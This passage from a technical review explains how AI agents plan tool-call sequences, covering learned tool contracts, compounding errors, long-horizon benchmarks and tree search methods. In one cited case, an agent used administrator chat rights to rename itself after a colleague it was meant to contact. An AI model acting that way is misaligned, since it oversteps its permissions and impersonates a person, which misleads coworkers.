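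If a robot moves from A to B, back to A and then to B again, one guess is that each place has a hidden fact that changes only when the robot arrives. SIFT rejects this guess because the robot arrives at B twice with nothing changing B's fact back in between. If leaving also changes the fact, B's fact becomes true, then false, then true again, which is consistent. SIFT has then found the predicate for the robot's location, although the concept of location was not in its input. Gösgens and colleagues proved that the learned rules are equivalent to the hidden ones if the record is varied enough.

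SIFT needs actions with unusually complete inputs. In Blocksworld, for instance, unstack has to name both the block the hand picks up and the block underneath. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) drops this requirement but also uses records of the states. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) worked out in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* how much of the state a program needs to be given to learn the rules. If a delivery robot's commands name the cell it moves to and the object it picks up, the program can learn the rules from the commands alone. If the movement commands are only "right" and "up", it also needs the robot's position and the layout of the grid.

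These guarantees apply when an ordinary classical model generated the record. If a shop's log never showed an action happening twice to the same order, SIFT would infer that the action uses something up, which is close to the unwritten rule against refunding an order twice. A single order with two legitimate partial refunds would rule out that inference. The log also omits much relevant information, such as changes colleagues made in other software.

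### How Contract2Tool builds a contract

*Contract2Tool* uses both descriptions and records. A language model reads some combination of a tool's name, description, input and output schema, documentation and traces, which are records of calls with the state before and after each one. It outputs a contract with four fields: what the tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and, optionally, what it costs. A contract for issue_refund might look like this:

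```
tool: issue_refund
requires: order_id, item_price
produces: refund_issued
risk: high
```

The model may use different words for the same thing, such as "order number" in one contract and "order identifier" in another. A normalization step therefore maps its terms to a fixed vocabulary of state variables, and a validation step checks that every variable in the contract belongs to that vocabulary. Without these steps, a program wouldn't match the output of list_orders to the input of get_order.

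The benchmark has 100 artificial tools with known contracts. The table shows how closely the learned contracts matched them. An F1 score of 1 means a contract lists exactly the right items, and the score falls if it omits any or adds wrong ones. The first four rows are averages over several models, and the last is for Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Exactly correct contracts |
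|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| The above and the schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| The above and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Documentation and traces (Opus 4.8) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

The near-perfect scores for preconditions don't show that a model can discover a condition such as "the customer has paid". In this benchmark, a precondition is typically a piece of information that a tool needs, such as an event identifier, and the tool's schema already lists its inputs.

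Effects were harder to learn from documentation. Several models reasonably wrote that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the benchmark's next tool requires the identifier of one event. Traces helped so much because they show that the identifier becomes available after the search.

### Using contracts to hide tools

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) introduces causal minimal tool filtering, which uses the contracts to limit which tools the agent can see. The filter's state *s* is the set of variables available so far. A tool with requirements *R* and products *E* can run if *R* ⊆ *s*, and the next state is *s* ∪ *E*. The filter uses breadth-first search to find the shortest chain of tools that produces the goal, then shows the agent only the first tool in the chain. After the agent calls that tool, the filter updates the state and searches again.

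Here are contracts for the four tools needed to refund the kettle, leaving out the message to the customer:

| Tool | Requires | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| find_customer | email | customer_id |
| list_orders | customer_id | order_id |
| get_order | order_id | item_price |
| issue_refund | order_id, item_price | refund_issued |

The agent starts with the customer's email address, and the goal is `refund_issued`. The only chain that works is `find_customer`, `list_orders`, `get_order`, `issue_refund`, so the agent sees these tools one at a time in that order.

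Suppose the learned contract for issue_refund also requires manager_approval. The variable is in the vocabulary, but none of the shop's tools produces it. The filter can't find any chain that reaches the goal, so it hides every tool, including issue_refund and the one the agent needs to look up the customer.

A missing precondition causes the opposite problem. If the contract requires only order_id, the shortest chain skips get_order. Once list_orders returns the two order numbers, the filter shows only issue_refund. The agent has to guess the amount and which order contains the kettle, because the filter has hidden get_order, which would have returned both.

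Some mistakes are still possible even with the correct contracts. The state records that order_id is available but not whether it belongs to the kettle or the lamp. The filter also never removes anything from the state, as in the simplified problems that planners use to estimate distance. It therefore cannot represent that an order is no longer refundable after a refund is issued.

### How well does the filter work?

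*Contract2Tool* first tests the filter alone on 283 steps of the benchmark's reference solutions. With contracts that Opus 4.8 learned from documentation, the filter showed the right tool at 84.1% of the steps, a wrong tool at 8.1% and no tool at 7.8%. With contracts learned from traces, it showed the right tool at every step.

In the next test, four language models attempted 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. Opus 4.8 produced the learned contracts from both documentation and traces.

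| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 0.775 | 26,172 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 0.620 | 4,482 |
| Every tool whose preconditions hold | 5.7 | 0.620 | 4,648 |
| Next tool in the chain, correct contracts | 1 | 0.990 | 2,532 |
| Next tool in the chain, learned contracts | 1 | 0.980 | 2,528 |

The whole difference between correct and learned contracts came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose success rate was 0.96 with correct contracts and 0.92 with learned ones. A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, failed nearly every task even with correct contracts, apparently because it had trouble making tool calls, so the averages exclude it.

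Filtering tools by preconditions alone did worse than showing the model all 100 tools. The improvement came from searching for a chain of tools that reaches the goal, which requires effects as well as preconditions. In Suresh Babu and Iyer's earlier experiment, showing every tool in the chain and showing only the next one both had a success rate of 0.99. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools visible, so for that model the filter's main benefit was cutting token use from 24,858 to 1,819 per task.

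An agent that sees only one tool does not have to choose which tool comes next. Breadth-first search does the planning, and the language model supplies the inputs. The success rate of 0.980 therefore mainly measures whether the learned contracts lead the search to the benchmark's intended solution.

The benchmark makes this easier than it would be in a real shop because it supplies the state variables, and choosing them is much of the work of writing a contract. If a model proposed a requirement such as within_30_days that wasn't among these variables, the validation step would flag it as invalid. Each task's goal is also already expressed in these variables, unlike a customer's complaint.

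The traces come mainly from successful runs of the benchmark's reference solutions. They show the same kinds of step the filter has to reproduce and contain few of the failures that could reveal a missing precondition. The tools are simulated and return fixed outputs, so they never time out, report a false success or change their behavior after an update. *Contract2Tool* acknowledges most of these limits and suggests testing on real logs that include failed calls.

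### The case for a closed approximation

Reconstructing preconditions and effects replaces the open problem with a closed approximation. Whether a language model writes PDDL or a program learns contracts, the result is a finite set of predicates or variables and a fixed rule for each action. A planner can guarantee that its plan follows those rules, but the guarantee doesn't cover conditions that the rules omit.

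The approximation can still be useful, partly because it doesn't have to include everything. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues) combines a planner with language-model agents to book a trip. The planner decides that the traveler needs a flight, a hotel and a taxi. An agent then chooses the flight, using details such as prices and the budget that the PDDL leaves out. Listing every airline, departure time and layover in the PDDL would make the planning problem enormous. For the refund, a planner could likewise make sure that get_order comes before issue_refund, while a language model writes the reason and the message.

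Daneshi and colleagues also expect the approximation to be wrong sometimes. After each booking, a monitoring program checks for problems. If a call failed, the agent tries again. If the booking conflicts with the plan or the schedule, another agent updates the PDDL state and the planner makes a new plan. Their travel system is a case study, so it doesn't show how often the design works. This kind of monitoring would also miss a refund on day 45, because the refund would not produce a visible conflict.

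Explicit rules are also easier to correct than a model's behavior. Guan and colleagues point out that a user who fixes an action's rule once doesn't have to repeat the correction for later plans. A manager who has never seen PDDL could read the rule for issue_refund and notice that the 30-day limit is missing.

The harm from a wrong contract depends on the tool. If the contract for search_help omits a precondition, the agent may waste a call, but if the contract for issue_refund omits one, the shop may lose money. An unnecessary precondition is therefore the safer mistake for issue_refund, provided the agent asks a person for help when no chain reaches the goal. Suresh Babu and Iyer suggest a similar fallback. They also suggest that people could write the contracts for safety-critical tools by hand and let a program derive others from schemas, documentation or traces. In the shop, only issue_refund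 would need a handwritten contract, since it is the only one of the six tools that moves money.

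## Why do long chains and irrelevant steps cause plans to fail?

The kettle refund needs five calls, but an agent can easily make eight. It might search the help pages, look up the wrong order or send the customer an extra message. Some extra calls are harmless, but others use up a limited resource or spoil the result, and every call is another chance to make a mistake.

### Harmless, costly and harmful steps

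An irrelevant step is one that a plan would succeed without. Many are harmless. If the agent calls search_help and gets an article about cleaning kettles, the refund can still go ahead.

A wasteful step leaves the plan working but uses up a limited resource. Each search adds text for the model to process, and 30 searches might reach the agent's call limit. Sending the refund message twice wastes the customer's time.

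A harmful step makes an otherwise working plan fail. Suppose the agent uses send_message to announce the refund, and issue_refund then returns an error. The customer now has false information, and no tool can take the message back. Even search_help, which changes nothing in the shop's records, can be harmful. If it returns an old article with a 14-day limit, the agent may wrongly refuse the refund.

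Some steps look irrelevant only in hindsight. If the agent reads the refund rules before paying and finds that the order qualifies, the plan would have worked without that step, but the agent couldn't have known this in advance.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

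### Counting plans with the same result

Suppose the refund's five calls have a fixed order, and the agent can also make any of 20 harmless calls, such as help searches on different subjects. If it makes three of these, the plan has eight calls. The extra calls can occupy any three of the eight positions, and each can be any of the 20, so the number of possible sequences is

C(8, 3) × 20³ = 56 × 8,000 = 448,000.

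All of them issue the same refund. With four extra calls, there are more than 20 million.

A classical planner avoids most of this work by comparing states. If an action leaves the state unchanged, the planner has already visited the resulting state and can discard it. In this example, it would try the 20 harmless calls in each of the five states before the goal and discard all 100 results.

To do the same, an agent's search program would need the information that search_help changes nothing. Otherwise it can compare only transcripts, and all 448,000 are different. The harmless calls don't make any of these plans wrong, but a search with a limited budget may use it on variations of one plan instead of trying another.

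### How errors compound

Errors compound over tool calls as they did in the Sokoban corridors. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing 20 steps is about 36% (0.95²⁰). Extra steps therefore lower the chance of success even when they are harmless if done correctly. Adding three steps to the five-step refund would lower its chance of success from 77% (0.95⁵) to 66% (0.95⁸).

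*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses these assumptions to work out how long a task an agent can handle. If its accuracy per step is *p*, its success rate falls to *s* at a length of

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

An agent with 95% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 14 steps. At 99%, it has an even chance of completing 69, so a small improvement in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a similar model to time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

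Some real agents depart from this model by repairing their mistakes. If the agent with 95% accuracy per step catches and fixes half its errors, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%.

Errors can also be concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake in half its tasks and gets each step right 90% of the time in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 95%, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks, because it completes all of the first group and 12% of the second.

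Success can also be lower than predicted. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the predicted rate is 0.758⁴, or 33%, but it completed only 22%. The study suggests that one error leads to others. This can't fully explain the gap, because if one unrepaired error ruins a task, later errors make no difference.

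A better explanation is that each step is harder in a long task, even when everything has gone well so far. For example, GLM-4.5 Air did not complete the first subtask in 25% of its runs on the longest tasks, compared with 1% on short tasks. Yet average success across the ten models was about the same on the longest tasks (52%) as on the next longest (51%), which simple compounding would not predict either.

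*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Some failures are more sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered.

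### Errors that agents don't notice

Wang and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, analyze 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. The first error that contributed to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a check flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but the response never removed the error. The study included only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents correct a mistake and go on to succeed.

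*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested recovery more directly by having models take over from their own failed attempts at tasks involving several computer applications. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of tasks from a clean start, but the leading models rescued only 22% to 24% of their failed attempts. A lower success rate was likely because the models had already failed these tasks. Still, the six models tested noticed the earlier error without a hint in only 20% to 38% of cases, and took an average of 9 to 42 steps to do so.

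Agents are much more likely to recover from mistakes when they get feedback. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that coding agents often overlook their mistakes but recover because the software they are working on reports errors. Agents that operate ordinary computer applications get less feedback and tend to stay stuck even after noticing a mistake. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but left out later steps that nothing prompted them to take.

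### A test with 1,665 tools

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, combined long chains, irrelevant tools and silent failures in one benchmark. Despite its name, it contains no Blocksworld or Logistics problems. Its 327 tasks are questions about a retailer's records, such as which account paid for an order when the only clue is the number of a delivery attempt. One solution to that task takes eight calls:

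delivery attempt → shipment → order → return request → return review → refund → payment authorization → payment attempt → account number.

The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls. Of the 1,665 tools, 185 work normally. Another 925 are decoys, whose descriptions mention a fault such as outdated data. The remaining 555 appear only when the benchmark blocks a working tool.

The agent can't see the full list of tools. At each turn, it either searches for tools, calls one, or gives its answer, with a limit of 100 turns. It can search forward, for tools that accept the information it has, or backward, for tools that produce the information it needs. It can also search by both.

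Liu and colleagues tested ten models. The table shows the six best when no tools were blocked.

| Model | Correct answers | Average turns | Searches per tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.06% | 20 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.08% | 31 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.19% | 58 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.90% | 23 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.96% | 19 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.07% | 11 | 2.0 |

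Gemini 3.5 Flash took three times as many turns as Gemini 3.1 Pro but solved fewer tasks, so searching more was not enough. The direction of search seems to matter too. Some of the weakest models searched almost entirely forward, including Llama 3.1 8B, which made about 17 forward searches for every backward one and solved no tasks. Across the ten models, those that searched backward more often were usually more accurate (a correlation of 0.80), although stronger models may be better at both searching backward and solving tasks.

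Liu and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B 185 tasks that needed only one tool call, and it solved 86%. If each call in a longer task independently had the same 86% chance of success, the model should have solved 47% of five-call tasks and 26% of nine-call tasks, but it solved none of the 327. A one-call task supplies both the starting information and the target, so the model can search for a tool that connects them, whereas in a longer task it also has to work out the intermediate information.

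### When tools stop working

In the blocked version of the benchmark, replacements take the place of some of the tools the agent needs. They come in three kinds:

- **Explicit failure:** the tool returns an error, such as "endpoint unavailable".
- **Silent failure:** the tool returns a useless value without an error, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund.
- **Misleading tool:** the tool does something related but different, such as looking up the status of an order instead of a refund.

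At least one solution always remains. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.90% to about 30% when only one solution was left, and to 11.36% when that solution was the longest one.

When Liu and colleagues tested the three kinds separately, silent failures reduced accuracy most for all four models compared. When all three were mixed, the models passed the false value from a silent failure into a later call 42% of the time, but they never passed on an error message. Misleading tools caused little trouble because the models rarely called them. They made up no more than 3% of any model's replacement tools. The models could tell from the descriptions that these tools did something else, but a tool that fails silently has the same description as a working one.

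Extra attempts improved most models by less than five percentage points. Whenever an agent gave a wrong answer in the blocked version, the researchers told it that the answer seemed incorrect and asked it to keep exploring, up to five times. An agent in real use would not get this help, because the prompts depended on knowing the correct answer.

### Agents had often found the right tool

To see where the failed runs went wrong, Liu and colleagues counted a call as progress if it produced a new value that at least one solution needed. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures without blocking, the model made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never progressed again.

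When agents in failed runs made a call that made no progress, they had already retrieved at least one useful tool 78.0% of the time, or 71.1% with blocking. Without blocking, about three-quarters of these calls used recently retrieved tools. When a useful tool was available, it often came from an earlier search. But forgetting isn't the whole explanation, because after going off course, agents retrieved a useful tool again in 42.5% of cases and often still didn't use it.

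In only 3% of failures, the agent went off course, made progress again and still failed. The sample excludes runs in which agents recovered and answered correctly, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents recover.

The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77% of its failures, even though the prompt guaranteed a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without finding an answer in 91% of its failures, and Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 82% of its failures.

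### Why a program would find these tasks easy

PlanBench-XL's hidden structure is much simpler than that of most classical planning problems. Like the tool filter in *Contract2Tool*, it tracks only which types of information the agent has obtained, and no tool call removes any of them.

A program given this structure has little to search. It could check all 185 working tools, add whatever information they produce, and repeat. Because there are only 56 types of information, it would need at most 55 rounds, or about 10,000 checks, to determine whether an answer was reachable. Liu and colleagues' program works backward from the target and lists every valid solution that has no unnecessary tools. In Blocksworld, a planner also has to consider how actions interfere with each other.

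The hard part for the agent is guessing which intermediate information it needs, describing it well enough to find a tool, and remembering useful tools from earlier searches. Each type of information has several names, and some types are easy to confuse. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Flash looked up the customer's default payment method instead of the one used for the purchase. Both were pm_9001, so the model's response matched the stored answer, but the benchmark still marked it wrong.

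An unnecessary call to a working tool uses up a turn here but never makes a later call impossible. An agent that goes off course after such a call can still reach the solution, and it fails because it doesn't return to it. In a real shop, some mistakes are irreversible, such as refunding the wrong order, and PlanBench-XL provides little evidence about how well agents avoid them.

### The effect of irrelevant tools

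Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026), in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, tested three newer, smaller models on 75 PlanBench-XL tasks. When each model received only the tools it needed, GPT-6 Luna solved 76% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash solved all of them. With a catalog of 1,897 tools, the best method solved only 23% with GPT-6 Luna, 37% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 39% with GLM-5.3 Flash. Two of the models could therefore handle a chain of at least five calls when the tools were chosen for them.

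These scores aren't comparable with the original ones, because Mazhar and colleagues used a different search system and also required the agent to call all the tools in the solution. Their search often missed the right tools. With GPT-6 Luna, their method found all the tools for a complete solution in only 83 of the 327 tasks, but it answered 82% of those tasks correctly. The original search returned every working tool that matched the agent's request, which helps explain why the original agents often failed to use tools they had already found.

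Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, measured the effect of distracting tools by adding two to ten that resembled the useful ones but were irrelevant to the task. In one test, the model had to write the whole plan at once. In the other, it received the results so far and predicted the next one to three actions. Another language model judged the answers.

| Model | Whole plan | Whole plan, tools added | Next actions | Next actions, tools added |
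|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 55.4% | 85.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 67.0% | 86.7% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2% | 69.9% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 21.4% | 73.3% | 69.6% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the larger losses on whole plans to accumulated mistakes in choosing tools. This explanation fits GPT-5 fairly well. The added tools lowered its next-action score by about 8%. An 8% loss at each of four steps would lower its whole-plan score by about 27%, close to the actual 28%. The explanation doesn't fit Gemini 3 Pro, whose next-action score rose slightly while its whole-plan score fell.

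A model that acts one step at a time can also use each result to choose its next action. In a separate test, the researchers replaced an important tool's result with an error and supplied an alternative tool. GPT-5 switched to the alternative 76% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. All the models became less accurate when they had to predict three actions ahead instead of one.

### Which decision causes the most failures?

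In *PSE*, Cao and Liu (2026) split each turn of an agent's work into three decisions. Planning determines whether to search for tools, use one or stop. Selection chooses a tool from those already found, and execution fills in its inputs. Claude Opus 5.5 made all three decisions in one version of the agent. In the other versions, a weaker model, either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, made one of the three decisions in its place.

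The agents attempted 600 tasks in simulated business software, each once, and a program checked whether the final records were correct.

| Decision given to the weaker model | Success with Haiku | Success with Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None (Opus makes all three) | 33% | 33% |
| Planning | 19% | 28% |
| Selection | 26% | 32% |
| Execution | 23% | 30% |

Planning mattered most with both models. The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for Haiku, including a fall from 29% to 15% for planning, but the ranking is the same. "Planning" is meant narrowly here, since the planning model doesn't write out a sequence of calls. Its mistakes include stopping too early and searching for the wrong thing, which were also common in PlanBench-XL.

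Cao and Liu then gave each model a description of typical workflows and a fixed set of tools for each business area, so it no longer had to search. Opus's success rate rose to 55%. Haiku's rose from 14% to 38%, which was higher than Opus's without help. They conclude that knowing how the work is normally done can make up for weaker planning. But the fixed set contained only tools listed for the test tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from having fewer irrelevant tools to consider.

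### Longer tasks in late 2026

Newer models can complete much longer chains. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks in a computer terminal, such as repairing scientific software. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing or nearly completing 37 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 32.

Thirty of the tasks required the agent to work out how a program behaved from examples and then reproduce it. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of these, typically in 37 steps. With 95% accuracy per step and no recovery, an agent would complete a 37-step task only 15% of the time. To match GPT-6 Astra's 80% success rate, it would need about 99.4% accuracy per step. GPT-6 Astra may well be less accurate than that and still succeed, because it can run its program, compare the output with the examples and fix any differences.

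GPT-6 Astra also repeated commands less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which typically needed 67 steps to solve a task. In the first 40 steps of longer runs on these tasks, 28% of Astra's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% of Sol's.

On 24 of the 77 tasks, every model failed. Half of these tasks involved finding and repairing faults in existing work, and Li and colleagues attribute those failures to the difficulty of sustained debugging. Many of the failed runs made considerable progress. On the 30 tasks that involved reproducing a program, the models passed the final test only 22% of the time, but their average score was 65% when partial progress counted.

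## How do search methods find tool plans, and which ones help?

Search methods keep several partial plans and compare them, so an agent that has taken a wrong step can return to an earlier point and try something else. These methods have raised scores on several tool benchmarks, but the largest gains came when researchers also supplied knowledge of the task, such as the stages of the work or a check on the final answer.

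### From one call at a time to a tree

Many tool-using agents follow ReAct, a method from 2022. The language model writes a short piece of reasoning, makes one call, reads the result and repeats. The five-call kettle refund fits this pattern. ReAct uses little compute and lets the model respond to errors, but the model commits to each call without trying alternatives.

Tree search keeps the alternatives. Each node in the tree is a history of calls and results, and each branch adds one more call. The search repeats four steps:

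1. Propose several possible next calls.
2. Execute each call, or predict its result.
3. Score the resulting histories.
4. Continue from the most promising one, which may be on an earlier branch.

A language model usually proposes the actions, so each node has only a few branches even when a tool accepts unlimited inputs. The methods differ more in how they determine what each action leads to. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), the language model both proposes actions and predicts the resulting states, so the search doesn't execute any actions. Other methods call the tools and use the real results.

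### ToolChain\* and A\* search

A\* search (pronounced "A star") is a standard way of finding the cheapest route to a goal. It always extends the partial plan *n* with the lowest total

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g* is the cost so far and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost. A classical planner can calculate *h* from preconditions and effects. *ToolChain* (2023) presents a method, ToolChain\*, that does without them. It uses

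*h*(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁)^β × (1 − *h*₂)^(1 − β).

Here *h*₁ measures how far through the earlier plans stored in memory the latest call usually appears. For *h*₂, the language model predicts the rest of the plan, and the method calculates what share of the whole plan is already complete. β sets the weight of each part.

Suppose get_order usually comes 60% of the way through past refunds, and the model generates a five-call plan with get_order third. Both parts are 0.6, so *h* is 0.4. For find_customer, the first of the five calls, both parts are 0.2 and *h* is 0.8. The cost so far also uses the memory. It is lower for plans that resemble remembered ones and for calls that the model proposes repeatedly.

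In tests on home searches, trip bookings, spreadsheets and simulated housework, ToolChain\* with GPT-4 succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.6% for ReAct. The gap was wider with the weaker GPT-3.5, at 68.5% to 59.3%. Some of that gain came from ToolChain\*'s memory of past plans, since removing either of the two terms that use it lowered the GPT-3.5 score by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

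### LATS and Monte Carlo tree search

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, introduced LATS, which adapts a method that has been successful in the board game Go. Starting from the request, LATS moves down the tree by choosing the child node *s* with the highest value of

UCT(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *w* √(ln *N*(*p*) / *N*(*s*)).

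*V*(*s*) is the average score of attempts that pass through node *s*, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to *s*, and *N*(*p*) is the number of visits to its parent, *p*. The second term is a bonus for rarely visited nodes, and *w* sets its size.

For example, suppose find_customer returns nothing for the customer's email address. One branch searches for the customer's own name, and another searches for a partner whom the message mentions. After ten visits, with *w* = 1, the numbers might look like this:

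| Branch | Visits | Average score | Bonus | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own name | 8 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.14 |
| Partner's name | 2 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 1.47 |

The search tries the partner's name next, despite its lower average, because it has tried that branch only twice. Once it has a new score *r*, it updates every node on the path:

*V*(*s*) = (*V*old(*s*) × (*N*(*s*) − 1) + *r*) / *N*(*s*).

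*N*(*s*) includes the new visit. If the next two attempts with the partner's name both score 0, that branch's average falls to 0.20 and its UCT to 0.99. The other branch's UCT is then 1.16, so the search returns to that branch.

The scores come mainly from a language model, which rates the progress based on the tool calls and results so far. LATS also gives higher scores to actions that the model proposes often. When an attempt fails, the model writes a note about what went wrong for use in later attempts.

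With GPT-3.5, LATS doubled ReAct's performance on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. It raised the average score on WebShop, a simulated online store, by 22.1 points. These tasks usually need few tool calls. In the HotPotQA tests, the environment gave feedback based on the correct answer.

### A test that needs 20 or more calls

In *ML-Tool-Bench*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) tested search on much longer tasks. They chose 15 challenges from Kaggle, a website that hosts data prediction competitions. The tasks include predicting taxi fares and identifying bank customers likely to leave. An agent has 61 tools for loading and cleaning data, creating new variables, fitting statistical models and making predictions. A solution typically takes at least 20 tool calls, and one successful run took 80.

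A model can't copy a table with thousands of rows into a tool call, so the tools store their results under names. One call might load a table and save it as "train", and the next call refers to "train". In tree search, each node stores only the objects its own call produced. A later call can use any object on the path from the root to its node, but none from other branches.

Each branch has its own table, so the agent can safely go back to an earlier step. If one branch fills in missing ages with the average and another deletes the incomplete rows, neither changes the other's table, and the original is still available at the node where they split. With a single shared table, one bad tool call could force the agent to start again.

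Chittepu and colleagues compared ReAct and LATS with three of their own versions of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The first rewards the agent only for fitting a model or producing a valid file of predictions. The second, staged rewards, gives credit for intermediate progress. The third, Hierarchical MCTS, divides the task into smaller ones. They ran each method ten times per challenge and measured how many runs were valid and where the predictions would have placed on the public leaderboard. The table gives medians across the 15 challenges, and a higher percentile is better.

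| Method | GPT-4o: valid runs | GPT-4o: percentile | GPT-4.1-mini: valid runs | GPT-4.1-mini: percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 60% | 0.58 | 30% | 0 |
| LATS | 60% | 7.17 | 20% | 0 |
| Tree search, final reward only | 60% | 7.12 | 10% | 0 |
| Tree search, staged rewards | 80% | 9.36 | 70% | 14.43 |
| Hierarchical MCTS | 70% | 17.10 | 80% | 16.32 |

With GPT-4o, the hierarchical method's median was 16.52 percentile points above ReAct's and 9.93 above LATS's. The 9.93-point gap is larger than the usual benefit over LATS, since the median of the per-challenge differences was almost zero. The hierarchical method beat LATS on eight challenges, lost on six and tied on one. With GPT-4.1-mini, its advantage over LATS was much more consistent, with 12 wins, three ties and no losses.

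Both models were old by the time of the study. Running newer models such as GPT-5.2 would have exceeded Chittepu and colleagues' $5,000 budget, because a single search can require hundreds of requests to a model.

### Why did scoring by a language model fail?

The model that scores progress in LATS has to read the entire history of a branch, and its ratings become inconsistent as calls, error messages and descriptions of data accumulate. In one failed run, a branch had fitted a predictive model, but LATS gave priority to other branches that had failed, and it never produced a valid answer. LATS was also the most expensive method, at about $75 for ten runs on each of five challenges with GPT-4.1-mini, compared with $7 for ReAct and $22 for the hierarchical method.

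Asking for each rating several times and taking the average removes random variation, but it doesn't help if the model consistently prefers the wrong branch. In *PAC-CF*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this on a route-planning puzzle with 50 locations, averaging 16 ratings for each possible next step. At the points where the ratings conflicted with the best route, the best next step ranked about fifth on average, and a search that kept only the top four candidates would have discarded it 64% of the time.

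Their smaller example uses a number game in which the player has to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. Imagine that a model gives these average ratings to three possible first moves:

| First move | Numbers left | Rating | Can still reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 7, 8, 2 | 80 | No |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 4, 7, 1 | 76 | Yes: 7 − 1 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24 |

If the search keeps just the top two moves, it loses the only solution. Qian and colleagues also proved a condition under which discarding a candidate is safe. If a model's average rating can be wrong by up to *L* points in either direction, their guarantee requires the true difference between two candidates to be more than 4*L*. For errors of up to five points, the guarantee requires a difference of more than 20, however many ratings the search collects.

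Their method, PAC-CF, therefore discards candidates more cautiously. It first runs the search on practice problems with a reliable checker and records how far workable candidates fall behind the leader. It then sets a threshold and discards only candidates that are further behind than that. In the number game, any threshold of at least six points would keep the solution. Adding PAC-CF to an existing tool-search method with a limit of 100 requests per task raised its average score by 4.38 points. PAC-CF still depends on practice problems with known answers, which a shop may not have.

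### Stages and restricted tools

Chittepu and colleagues replaced the model's ratings with checks by a program. They divided each Kaggle task into ten stages, from loading the data to writing the prediction file. The data-cleaning stage, for instance, is complete when the table has no missing values. The agent receives the reward for completing a stage only once, and only if it has completed all earlier stages. A small penalty for each additional call discourages long branches that make no progress.

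The hierarchical method runs a separate search for each stage. It collects every solution to that stage up to a maximum number of calls, then starts the next stage from each of them. Keeping several solutions matters because a quick way of cleaning the data may lead to worse predictions later.

The agent also sees only the tools relevant to its current stage, and this restriction was essential to the hierarchical method. On five challenges with GPT-4.1-mini, the method had a median of 80% valid runs and a leaderboard percentile of 21.10. With all 61 tools available at every stage, it fell to 30% valid runs and a percentile of zero, no better than ReAct. By contrast, staged rewards without any restriction on tools reached 70% valid runs and a percentile of 16.99.

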